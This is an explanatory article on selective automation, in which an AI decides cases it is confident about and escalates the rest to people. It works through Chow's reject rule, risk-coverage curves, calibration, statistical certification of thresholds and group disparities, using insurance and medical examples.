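# Selective automation: letting AI decide the cases it is sure of and passing the rest to people

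## How handing over uncertain cases changes the reliability an AI needs

Selective automation divides a stream of similar cases between an AI system and people. The system decides cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest. An insurer might let a model settle routine claims and send unusual ones to a claims handler. A clinic might let software clear plainly normal scans and have radiologists read the others.

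The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces selective automation to work that Chow and Hellman published in 1970. The problem then was the same as it is now. A machine-learning model ordinarily returns an answer for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong.

Few businesses would let a model that gets 5% of its cases wrong work unsupervised. If the model passes the cases it is unsure about to people, they can catch nearly all of its mistakes by reviewing a fraction of the work, but only if nearly all of the mistakes are among those cases.

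### Terms, and a curve from ten cases

Abstention is the system's decision not to answer a case (older papers call it rejection). Escalation is passing such a case to a person. To decide when to abstain, the system needs a confidence score, a number for each answer that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The operator sets a threshold, and cases that score below it go to a person. The score may come from the model's internal probabilities, from the confidence the model states in words, or from a second model that grades the first one's answer.

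Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a model can be unsure for two reasons. The case may be ambiguous, meaning the available information doesn't settle the answer and more training data wouldn't help. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. If a confidence score detects only one kind of uncertainty, the AI will decide cases of the other kind instead of passing them to people.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) calls them the automation rate and the error rate among released outputs. In work on prediction sets, such as *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, 2019), "coverage" instead means how often a set of candidate outcomes contains the true one.

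Here are ten invented cases, sorted by confidence. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold just below that case, so that the system decides it and every case above it.

| Case | Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
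| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.63 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve (here to the nearest 5%):

```
selective risk
 30% |                                       *
 25% |                               *
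 20% |                   *               *
 15% |                       *   *
 10% |
  5% |
  0% |   *   *   *   *
     +---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+
        10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90 100
                     coverage (%)
```

The model gets three of the ten cases (30%) wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, it keeps four cases, gets them all right and escalates the other six. With a threshold of 0.70, it keeps seven and gets one wrong. A perfect confidence score would have ranked the three mistakes lowest, so selective risk would have stayed at zero up to 70% coverage. With a useless score, selective risk would be around 30% at any threshold.

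Raising the threshold can increase selective risk. Moving it from 0.70 to 0.85 raises the risk from 14% to 20%, because the system gives up two cases it had right and keeps the mistake at 0.88. Ten cases exaggerate the effect, but Cho and Sun prove that it can occur even without sampling noise. In the workflows they study, one model drafts an answer, a second scores it, and the first revises until the score passes. A stricter threshold there also changes which draft goes out, and the later draft may be worse.

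### The argument for 99.9%

People who doubt that AI can be trusted with serious work often count its reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, and that a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first. He applied this to work in which failure does too much damage, including production software as well as driving. In March 2026 VentureBeat applied the argument to company workflows, in which the AI must interpret a request, fetch context, call tools and check the result, and can fail at each step.

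In *george adams's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Adams writes that evaluators should test for a 99.9% completion rate, because current models are not robust enough to have much economic effect and because errors multiply when one task builds on another. If two consecutive tasks each have a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time; at 99.9% each, both succeed 99.8% of the time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on AI in software engineering, gives the general formula. If a task needs all *n* of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time.

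That paper calls the 36% an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Cascades do lower the figure, but correlation alone raises it, because failures concentrated in a few tasks leave more of the other tasks free of errors. Selective automation depends on failures being concentrated in this way.

Safety engineering sets much stricter requirements than 99.9%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard that requires a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a lower figure. It says that tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

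In 2024 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that missing nines of reliability were the main obstacle for AI agents. A year later he told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that this was probably the wrong diagnosis, and that agents lacked context and struggled with tasks of wide scope. His colleague Trenton Bricken, in the same conversation, still blamed the missing nines.

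### The reply: only the accepted cases need it

A task may require 99.9% accuracy because of the harm a mistake can do. If a model passes uncertain cases to people, it has to meet that requirement only on the cases it decides itself, because those are the only ones where its mistakes go out unchecked. A model that is right in 95% of all cases can be right in 99.8% of the ones it keeps, if its confidence scores are a good guide to which answers are correct.

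Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *READY or Not*, a Scale AI paper on deploying agents in businesses, that 80% accuracy alone doesn't determine whether an agent is ready for use. Readiness depends on whether the wrong 20% can be found and sent to a human, and how much that review costs. Karpathy makes the same point about call centres, where he expects an "autonomy slider", with AIs taking 80% of the volume and passing 20% to people. This doesn't contradict what he says about the march of nines in the same interview, because the two remarks concern different work, and a call-centre query can usually wait for a person.

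A car in traffic often can't hand uncertain cases to a person. But Karpathy suspects that driverless cars hand over more than passengers notice, with remote operators as backup, though he admits he is guessing about the details.

In the thread under Adams's post, a respondent argues instead that machine-learning research does not need high reliability, because little is lost when an experiment fails, and the researcher can run it in a sandbox and shut it down. Selective automation keeps the reliability requirement the same but applies it to fewer cases.

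*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm. It used photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye damage caused by diabetes. Doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of images and the algorithm on 4%. The best division of the images between the two brought the error down to about 3.5%. Most comparisons of human and machine would miss this gain by stopping at the first two figures and recommending the algorithm for every image.

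An average error of 4% did not mean a 4% risk on each image, because the errors were spread unevenly. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by how much better they expected the algorithm to do than the doctors, the algorithm made no mistakes on the first 44%. Ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which requires no extra computation, still gave an error-free 35%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator has to set the threshold before knowing where the first error falls.

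### Counting the errors of both parties

The escalated cases do not vanish from the accounts. People make mistakes on them too, so the error rate of the whole arrangement is

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × human error on the escalated cases

This formula is the simplest form of the objective that Raghu and colleagues set up. They add the algorithm's losses on the cases it keeps to the people's losses on the others. If every mistake counts the same, dividing that sum by the number of cases gives the formula.

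Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims. The model alone would get 500 wrong, and people alone would get 100 wrong. If the model decides only the 7,000 claims above a confidence threshold, it gets 0.2% of them, or 14, wrong. People decide the other 3,000.

| Arrangement | Model's errors | People's errors | Total | Claims people handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| People alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
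| Split, people err on 1% of escalated claims | 14 | 30 | 44 | 3,000 |
| Split, people err on 3% of escalated claims | 14 | 90 | 104 | 3,000 |
| Same split at random, people err on 1% | 350 | 30 | 380 | 3,000 |

If people err at their usual 1% on the escalated claims, total errors fall to 44, less than half the number people make alone. But the claims that are hard for a model may well be hard for people too. If human errors cluster in those 3,000 claims, at a rate of 3%, the total is 104. The insurer then gains no accuracy, though its staff have 7,000 fewer claims to decide.

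People would have handled the 3,000 hard claims under either arrangement, so their errors there cancel out of the comparison. The model takes over only the 7,000 easy claims. If people's 100 mistakes are spread evenly across all the claims, they would have made 70 on the easy ones, and the model's 14 is a large improvement. If 90 of those mistakes are on hard claims, people would have made only 10 on the easy ones, and the model is slightly worse than the people it replaces. The split is more accurate than people alone only if the model makes fewer mistakes than they would on the cases it keeps, and comparing overall error rates is not enough to establish that. This reasoning assumes that people do as well on hard claims when they see only those as when they see a mixture, which would need to be tested.

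In the table's third row, people decide 30 claims wrongly, 0.3% of the total, so even a flawless model could not bring this insurer to 99.9% accuracy. The insurer was 99% accurate when people decided every claim, so a 99.9% standard for the whole process is higher than anything it had achieved before.

Automating 70% of claims saves less than 70% of the staff's time when the claims left to people take longer. If a hard claim takes twice as long as an easy one, removing the 7,000 easy claims from a batch of 10,000 saves about 54% of the time. Similarly, METR warns that an AI agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways and need longer interventions.

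An employer can also use the saved time to improve accuracy. In the retina study, the doctors' total effort stayed fixed, so each image left to them got more readings, which accounted for part of the improvement to 3.5%. The insurer could have more than one handler read each of the 3,000 cases, which would lower its error rate but reduce the saving. The right threshold depends on how much the insurer values accuracy relative to the saving.

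### Where the demand for reliability has gone

The last row of the table shows what the confidence score contributes. If the model kept 7,000 claims at random, it would err on 5% of them, and the total would be 380 errors. For the model to make only 14 errors on the same number of claims, the score has to place 486 of its 500 mistakes, or 97%, in the bottom 30% of the ranking. That is demanding, and an overall accuracy of 95% does not show whether a model can do it. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

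Handing over uncertain cases shifts the need for reliability to the accuracy of the accepted answers and the system's ability to pick out the cases it should accept. If the system picks them out poorly, a careful operator can automate few cases, and a less careful one gets a high error rate among the accepted answers. Cho and Sun found both problems on a set of questions about financial reports, where the tolerated error rate was 5%. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either exceeded that limit or automated at most 1.3% of the tasks. Their own method, which sets the threshold by having experts judge a sample of the answers that would go out, automated 24.17% of the tasks at an error rate of around 1.20%. It automated only 2.50% when it had few expert judgments to use. The models were the same throughout, so the method automated more tasks because it had better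 evidence about which answers were safe.

The more reliable the AI has to be, the more of this evidence an operator needs. To be 95% sure that the error rate on accepted cases is below 1 in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 accepted cases in a row without a mistake. METR says that present benchmarks cannot measure reliability of 99% or more, since that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task length, and an answer key with far fewer than 1% errors. An insurer with 10,000 similar claims can measure reliability more easily than a benchmark designer can, provided that somebody checks the answers.

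Selective automation works less well for chains of steps than for single cases. Suppose the agent in the 20-step task handles each step alone 80% of the time, with a 0.2% error rate, and otherwise asks a person, who errs 1% of the time. If steps are independent, the task succeeds about 93% of the time, compared with 36% for the unaided agent. But the agent stops for a person four times per task on average, and only about 1% of tasks finish without a stop. The nines argument therefore still partly applies to long tasks, because escalation can lower their error rate but takes away most of the agent's autonomy.

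### How this differs from AI assistance

When AI only assists, a person reviews every case. For example, a programmer accepts or discards each change a coding assistant proposes. Rabanser and colleagues describe the reviewer as a backstop, and credit this arrangement for the wide use of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

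Selective automation saves labour because people don't check the cases the AI accepts. Cho and Sun observe that experts who must review every output still spend time on every task. For escalated cases, the person may start afresh or may see the model's suggestion, in which case the AI is assisting with that part of the work rather than automating it.

The two arrangements also let different mistakes through. Under assistance, an error gets through when the reviewer misses it, while under selective automation it gets through when the model is confident but wrong, because nobody reviews the case. The 14 bad claims in the example got through this second way. Unless the insurer audits a sample of accepted claims, it will learn of these errors only when claimants complain, and a claimant who was overpaid has little reason to complain.

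## What theory says about when to hand over a case

The insurer in the example above had a threshold but no rule for choosing it. In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out such a rule for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn print made some characters ambiguous, and an undetected misreading did more harm than setting a character aside for a person to inspect. Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and Chow's better-known 1970 sequel.

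### Chow's rule

Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and a handover cost *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. For each case the model gives every possible answer a probability, and *p* is the highest of these. If the system gives the most probable answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. Any other answer would cost more. Handing the case over costs *d*, whatever the truth turns out to be. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

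1 − *p* > *d*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *d*

The threshold is 1 − *d*. At exactly that value the two choices cost the same.

When costs are measured in money, *d* is the cost of a handover divided by the cost of an error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) rederives the rule for quantum measurements and writes the threshold as 1 minus this ratio. Suppose a wrongly decided claim costs the insurer $400 on average, and a handler's time costs $20 per claim. Then *d* is 20/400, or 0.05, and the threshold is 95%. If the model is 93% sure of a claim, letting it decide has an expected cost of $28, so the insurer should pay the $20 for a handler. At 97%, the expected cost is $12, so the system should decide.

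If a mistake cost $20,000 instead, the threshold would be 99.9%, because a mistake would cost a thousand times as much as having a person review the case. If a mistake cost only $40 and the claim had two possible outcomes, the insurer should never hand one over, because even a coin toss would cost $20 on average, the same as a review. At the other extreme, Combes and Ferrie point out that if handing over is free, it is optimal to hand over every case without consulting the model.

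Costs can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a handover cost that depends on the case, so a claim that needs an engineer's visit gets a lower threshold than one that needs a phone call. Errors can also differ in cost. In the 1957 paper, Chow remarks that misreading a four as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a nine. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim costs the insurer $1,000 and wrongly paying one costs $400. The model is 96% sure that one claim is valid and 96% sure that another is not. Paying the first has an expected cost of $16, so the system should pay it. Refusing the second has an expected cost of $40, so a handler should see it. When errors differ in cost, a single threshold for all answers is not enough, and the system has to compare the expected cost of each answer with the cost of a handover.

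### What the slope of the error-reject curve means

Chow (1970) studied how many errors an operator avoids by handing over more cases. The error-reject curve plots errors as a share of all cases against the share of cases handed over. It gives the same information as the risk-coverage curve, because errors as a share of all cases equal coverage times selective risk.

Chow proved that the slope of this curve at any point is −*d*, because the next cases escalated are those at the threshold, and the model is wrong on a fraction *d* of them. With the insurer's *d* of 0.05, escalating another 100 borderline claims removes five errors. The handlers' time costs $2,000, the same as the five errors would have cost, so the insurer should stop there.

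One of Chow's examples has two classes that overlap. Three-eighths of the cases fall in the overlap, where the more likely class is right two times out of three, and all the other cases are clear. The system gets one-eighth of all cases wrong if it decides everything, and none wrong if it hands over the overlap. It hands over three cases for each error it avoids, so doing this is worthwhile only if a handover is less than a third as bad as an error.

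On most curves, removing each further error takes steadily more handovers. When there are two possible answers, the AI is right about half the time on the first cases handed over, so handing over two of them removes about one error. Once the confidence threshold reaches 99.9%, removing one more error takes about a thousand handovers.

The slope describes the borderline case and is easy to confuse with the average. A threshold of 95% produces an error rate below 5% among accepted cases, because most of them are safer than the borderline case.

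### Setting a limit instead of a price

Many operators can't put a number on the harm an error does. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to return control to the driver. Without that number, an operator can set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage within that limit, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk.

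*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that these two problems and Chow's have solutions of the same form. The system picks its best answer for each case, ranks the cases by their probability of error, and accepts them in order, starting with the least likely to be wrong, until it reaches a cut-off. The solutions differ only in where the cut-off falls.

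If the operator caps the *average* error rate, the best cut-off admits individual cases that are riskier than the cap. Suppose 90% of the accepted claims each have a 0.01% chance of error and the other 10% each have a 0.9% chance. The average is just under 0.1%, which meets a 99.9% accuracy standard, but one accepted claim in ten has nine times the 0.1% risk. An operator who owes each claimant the same protection should cap the risk of each accepted claim, as Chow's rule does, and settle for lower coverage.

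### Calibration and ranking quality

Chow's rule compares the model's probability with a threshold derived from costs, so it works only if the model is calibrated. When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, so that a stricter one can apply to a class the model is overconfident about.

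However, the rule doesn't require the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a handover costs 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the top probability exceeds 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. Scores can therefore be badly off over most of their range and still give the right decisions, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

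Calibration and ranking quality are separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. A model that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for selecting cases. A threshold of 90% accepts every case, and any higher threshold accepts none. A model that reports 52% whenever it is right and 51% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two figures accepts all its correct answers and passes all its errors to people.

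Engineers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, for example by turning every 52% into 100%. This kind of rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't fix a model that ranks its answers badly.

The ranking can matter enough to make a less accurate model the better candidate for automation. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) set thresholds for seven fairly small language models, based on how much ten sampled answers to the same question disagreed in meaning. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 27% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B about 24%. With selective risk capped at 5%, Llama could answer 39% of the questions and Qwen only 18%. Dong and Shinnou found no acceptable threshold for Qwen in 34 of 100 random splits of the data. With the cap at 10%, the two models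 were almost level, at 61% and 62%. Llama did better under the stricter limit because fewer of its mistakes came with high confidence.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to one number, the area under it, which is the average of the selective risk over all levels of coverage. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the error rate to expect if somebody picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely. For the ten cases tabulated earlier, the area is about 13%. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 6%, and a useless one about 30%.

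An operator who chooses coverage to reach 99.9% accuracy cares about only one stretch of the curve, and the score with the better area under the whole curve can be the worse one there. For example, a model might get 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong and have two possible confidence scores. Score A ranks ten of the mistakes above every other case and the other 990 at the bottom. Score B ranks no mistakes in the top half and spreads all 1,000 evenly through the bottom half.

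| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Coverage at a selective risk of 1% or less | 91% | 53% |
| Coverage at a selective risk of 0.1% or less | none | 50% |

Score A has less than half the area and is a much better choice for an operator who tolerates 1% errors. An operator who tolerates only 0.1% cannot use it, because the ten confident mistakes keep the selective risk at 0.11% even when all 9,000 right answers are accepted. An area computed from a benchmark of 1,000 questions would probably not reveal this problem, since the benchmark would contain only one of those ten mistakes on average.

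### Certifying a threshold on a labelled sample

Chow showed that an operator who trusts the model's probabilities can calculate the error rate without checking any answers. Each accepted case is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of errors. If the model is overconfident, the sum is too low, and the operator can only discover this by having someone check answers.

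A low error rate on checked answers may still be luck. The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv allows for that, and it works on any trained model:

1. Fix the model and its confidence score, and collect labelled cases that played no part in the training.
2. Sort these cases by confidence and try a threshold. Count the accepted cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Compute an upper bound *b* on the true selective risk. This is the error rate at which a system would make *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases with probability only δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%.
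4. If *b* is below the operator's limit, try a lower threshold, to accept more cases. If it is above, try a higher one. Halve the range of remaining candidates each time.
5. When the range is down to one candidate, report that threshold and its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the solution of

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. Statisticians know it as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It assumes nothing about what the confidence score means. A poor score leads to low coverage, and the promise about errors still stands.

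Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, with δ set to 0.1%. One network, which sorted small pictures into ten categories, was wrong on 6.5% of them. With an error limit of 1%, the method accepted 79% of test pictures, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On a similar task with 100 categories, it accepted only 21% of pictures with a limit of 2%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it accepted 59% with the same limit, using a network that could name five candidate labels per picture. In all these tests, the error rate on accepted test pictures stayed below the certified bound.

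### What each nine costs

If the accepted sample contains no errors, the equation shrinks to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ. For 95% confidence this makes *n* roughly 3/*b*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Each further nine therefore takes ten times as many checked cases. Errors in the sample raise the number further:

| Limit on selective risk | Accepted cases needed with no errors | With 1 error | With 2 errors | With 5 errors |
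|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 105,000 |

Only accepted cases count, so if the threshold accepts 30% of the stream, an operator who labels cases as they arrive must label 10,000 to get 3,000 accepted ones.

The test with the smallest sample is also hard to pass. A system with a true selective risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of deciding 3,000 cases without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need to make only about one mistake in 28,000 cases. An operator who expects to meet a 0.1% limit by a modest margin should plan for a sample several times larger, which would allow a few errors.

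The error rate of the labels also has to be below the error limit. If the people who check the sample are wrong 1% of the time, a flawless model will appear to make 30 mistakes in 3,000 cases, and the operator will have to get each one rechecked.

The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of model. Dong and Shinnou compared the Clopper–Pearson bound with Hoeffding's, a simpler formula that gets no tighter when errors are rare. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions with a 5% error limit, Hoeffding's bound certified no threshold in any of 100 splits, while the Clopper–Pearson bound certified one every time and let the model answer 62% of the questions. The gap widens with stricter limits. At 0.1%, Hoeffding's bound would require about 1.5 million accepted cases without an error, compared with 3,000 for the Clopper–Pearson bound.

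### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A certificate at 95% confidence leaves up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that should have failed. If an operator ran 20 independent tests on thresholds that should all have failed, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 64%. Thresholds tested on the same sample share most of their cases, so the actual chance is lower, but the operator doesn't know by how much.

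The usual correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so 20 tests at 0.25% each have at most a 5% chance of producing at least one false pass, however much they overlap. The correction requires moderately more data. Certifying a limit of 0.1% takes about 6,000 error-free accepted cases with 20 thresholds and about 7,600 with 100, instead of 3,000 with one. An operator can avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one half of the data and certifying only that threshold on the other half.

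Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps in their search, which is 13 for a sample of 5,000. This correction is slightly too lenient. The early results determine which thresholds the later steps try, so strictly they should count every threshold the search might have tried. Dong and Shinnou's theorem is stricter because it requires a list of candidates drawn up before anyone sees the results.

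They then drop the correction in their experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing, which allows the full δ at each step if the tests follow a set order and stop at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues past failures, testing every score in the sample and keeping the last one that passes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the procedure that produced the results, although the average error rates stayed under the limit for most models and settings.

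One exception was the older Vicuna-13B with a 5% limit. The procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits of the commonsense questions, and in those 14 the test error averaged 5.5%. Even under the strict form of the guarantee, a run that returns no threshold is a success. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that end in a bad threshold, so when few runs return a threshold, a large share of those thresholds can be bad. An operator who tries one weak model after another until something passes faces the same risk, and also needs to divide δ by the number of models.

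Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, met a related problem when they chose a single threshold for 1,172 school science questions, aiming to keep the error rate within 10% with 95% confidence. Over 500 random splits of the data, the error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits, depending on the model, where they had expected at most 5%. They blame the small calibration sample of about 586 questions, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size, so that can't be the whole explanation. Their procedure tried 100 thresholds without dividing the 5% allowed chance of failure (δ) among them, which probably contributed. The way they counted violations probably did too, because a system whose true risk is just under 10% will often exceed 10% on a finite test set by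 chance.

### A weaker promise for fewer labels

Conformal risk control, a more recent method, limits the *expected* error rate. If an operator used it to choose a threshold many times, each time from a new sample, the error rates would average below the limit, but any one of them could exceed it. The method therefore gives no 95% assurance about the particular threshold the operator ends up with.

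The argument rests on exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the next new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new case is then no more likely to be an error than any other member of the group. The method assumes the worst about it, adds one imaginary error to the count, and requires

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

If the sample contains no errors, an error limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 accepted cases, about a third of the 3,000 needed for the stronger promise. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) give the minimum for any limit in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*.

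Xu and colleagues also explain why the method doesn't carry over directly to selective automation. The labelled cases help determine the threshold but the new case does not, so labelled and new cases are no longer interchangeable after selection. They therefore recompute the threshold for each new case with that case's score included, which restores the guarantee but takes more computation. They also offer a version that needs less computation, with a single fixed threshold and a different, probabilistic guarantee.

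Conformal risk control also needs a quantity that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, but selective risk can go up or down. Xu and colleagues get round this by returning a set of possible answers for each accepted case, since enlarging the set never makes it less likely to contain the correct one. But a system that returns both "pay" and "refuse" has not decided the claim. For systems that must give one answer or none, Dong and Shinnou use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead, as do Salem and colleagues, who still call the method conformal risk control.

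### What breaks the guarantee

All of these certificates assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. An insurer might certify a threshold on claims from the spring, and then a hailstorm in August might change the kinds of claims it receives. After a distribution shift like this, the certificate no longer guarantees any limit on the error rate.

The direct remedy is to label new cases and certify again. Salem and colleagues report that recalibration restored their method's guarantees after the wording of the prompts changed. But the operator first has to notice the shift. If the insurer audits 1% of the 7,000 claims that the model decides alone in each batch, it checks 70 claims per batch. Collecting the 3,000 cases that a 0.1% limit requires would take 43 batches, and by then the claims may have changed again. Large shifts show up much sooner, because a rise in the error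 rate to 5% would produce three or four mistakes in one batch's audit.

Novel cases are harder to guard against, because the model may be confident about them. A classifier typically divides all its probability among a fixed list of answers. If a scan shows a disease that isn't on the list, the classifier may still assign most of the probability to one wrong answer. A certificate's bound reflects such cases only in proportion to how often they occurred in the sample, so it doesn't account for kinds of cases that never occurred there.

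Engineers can add a separate detector that sends inputs unlike the training data to a person. They also have to set a threshold for this detector, but they have no labelled examples of the kinds of unusual input that have not yet appeared.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a more cautious approach, in which the AI decides a case only when every decision rule of a given type that fits all the training data gives the same answer. If the true rule is of that type, the AI's answers are never wrong. This holds even for unfamiliar inputs, because it depends on which rules fit the training data, not on how often each kind of case occurs.

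A system that must never err has lower coverage, meaning that it decides fewer of the cases itself. When the number of possible rules is finite, the share of cases left unanswered shrinks in proportion to one over the size of the training sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no general guarantee of coverage is possible when the number of rules is infinite. Even if the rules only draw a straight boundary between two classes, such a system has to hand over every case under some distributions of cases. They also assume noise-free data, in which the information in a case always settles the answer, and this is often untrue of insurance claims and medical scans.

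### Averages that hide groups

A limit on average risk lets a system do badly on a minority of cases. Suppose the insurer's model accepts 9,000 claims from households and 1,000 from small businesses, and makes five errors in each group. Its selective risk is the promised 0.1%, but the risk is 0.06% for households and 0.5% for businesses. If businesses later make up 30% of the accepted claims, the average rises to almost 0.2%, even though the error rate within each group hasn't changed.

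Handing over more cases can widen such gaps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in five image and text datasets, and accuracy fell for some groups as the system handed over more cases. This can happen when a model relies on a cue that works for most cases but misleads in one group. The model then makes mistakes in that group with high confidence, so a stricter threshold hands over cases it would have got right before those it gets wrong.

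Salem and colleagues found that with a 10% limit and a moderate change in the mixture of easy and hard questions, a single threshold broke the limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. They sorted the questions into easy and hard by the model's own confidence score, which builds some of the problem into the groups, but the failure persisted when they used a different model's score instead.

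Their remedy gives each group its own threshold, divides δ among the groups, and falls back on a broader group's threshold when a case doesn't pass its own group's. For two of the three models, the error rate then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B, from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma-3-4B. On a harder exam with ten options per question, none of the models could answer a useful share of the questions within a 10% error limit.

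The number of labels needed grows with the number of groups. To certify an error rate of at most 0.1% for 20 groups at once, an operator needs about 6,000 error-free accepted cases in each, or 120,000 altogether. The operator also has to know in advance which groups matter and be able to identify which group a new case belongs to. If the businesses that suffer are those with an unusual type of lease, and nobody recorded the lease type, separate thresholds for households and businesses won't help them.

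### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats a handover as a fixed price, as if the person on the other end were equally good at every case. If the person gets a case wrong with probability *h*, escalating it costs *d* + *h*. The system should hand the case over only when

1 − *p* > *d* + *h*

This is still Chow's rule, with a handover cost that varies from case to case. But *h* depends on the person as well as the case, so the model's confidence no longer settles the matter. Here are four claims with *d* at 0.05:

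| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the person decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.06 | person |
| 90% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.20 | model |
| 97% | 99% | 0.03 | 0.06 | model |
| 60% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.50 | model |

With a fixed handover cost of 0.05, Chow's rule would escalate the second and fourth claims too, and would lose by it both times.

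Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named this approach "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained the model to account for the later decision-maker's behaviour, and found that the combined system could become both more accurate and less biased, even when the decision-maker was inconsistent. A model trained this way can focus on the cases that people find hard and be less accurate on the ones it will hand over anyway. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more possible answer and train a single model to choose among the answers. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their training objective leads to the best rule for deferring.

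The retina study described earlier showed such a gain. Ranking images by the algorithm's expected advantage over the doctors gave a longer error-free stretch than ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

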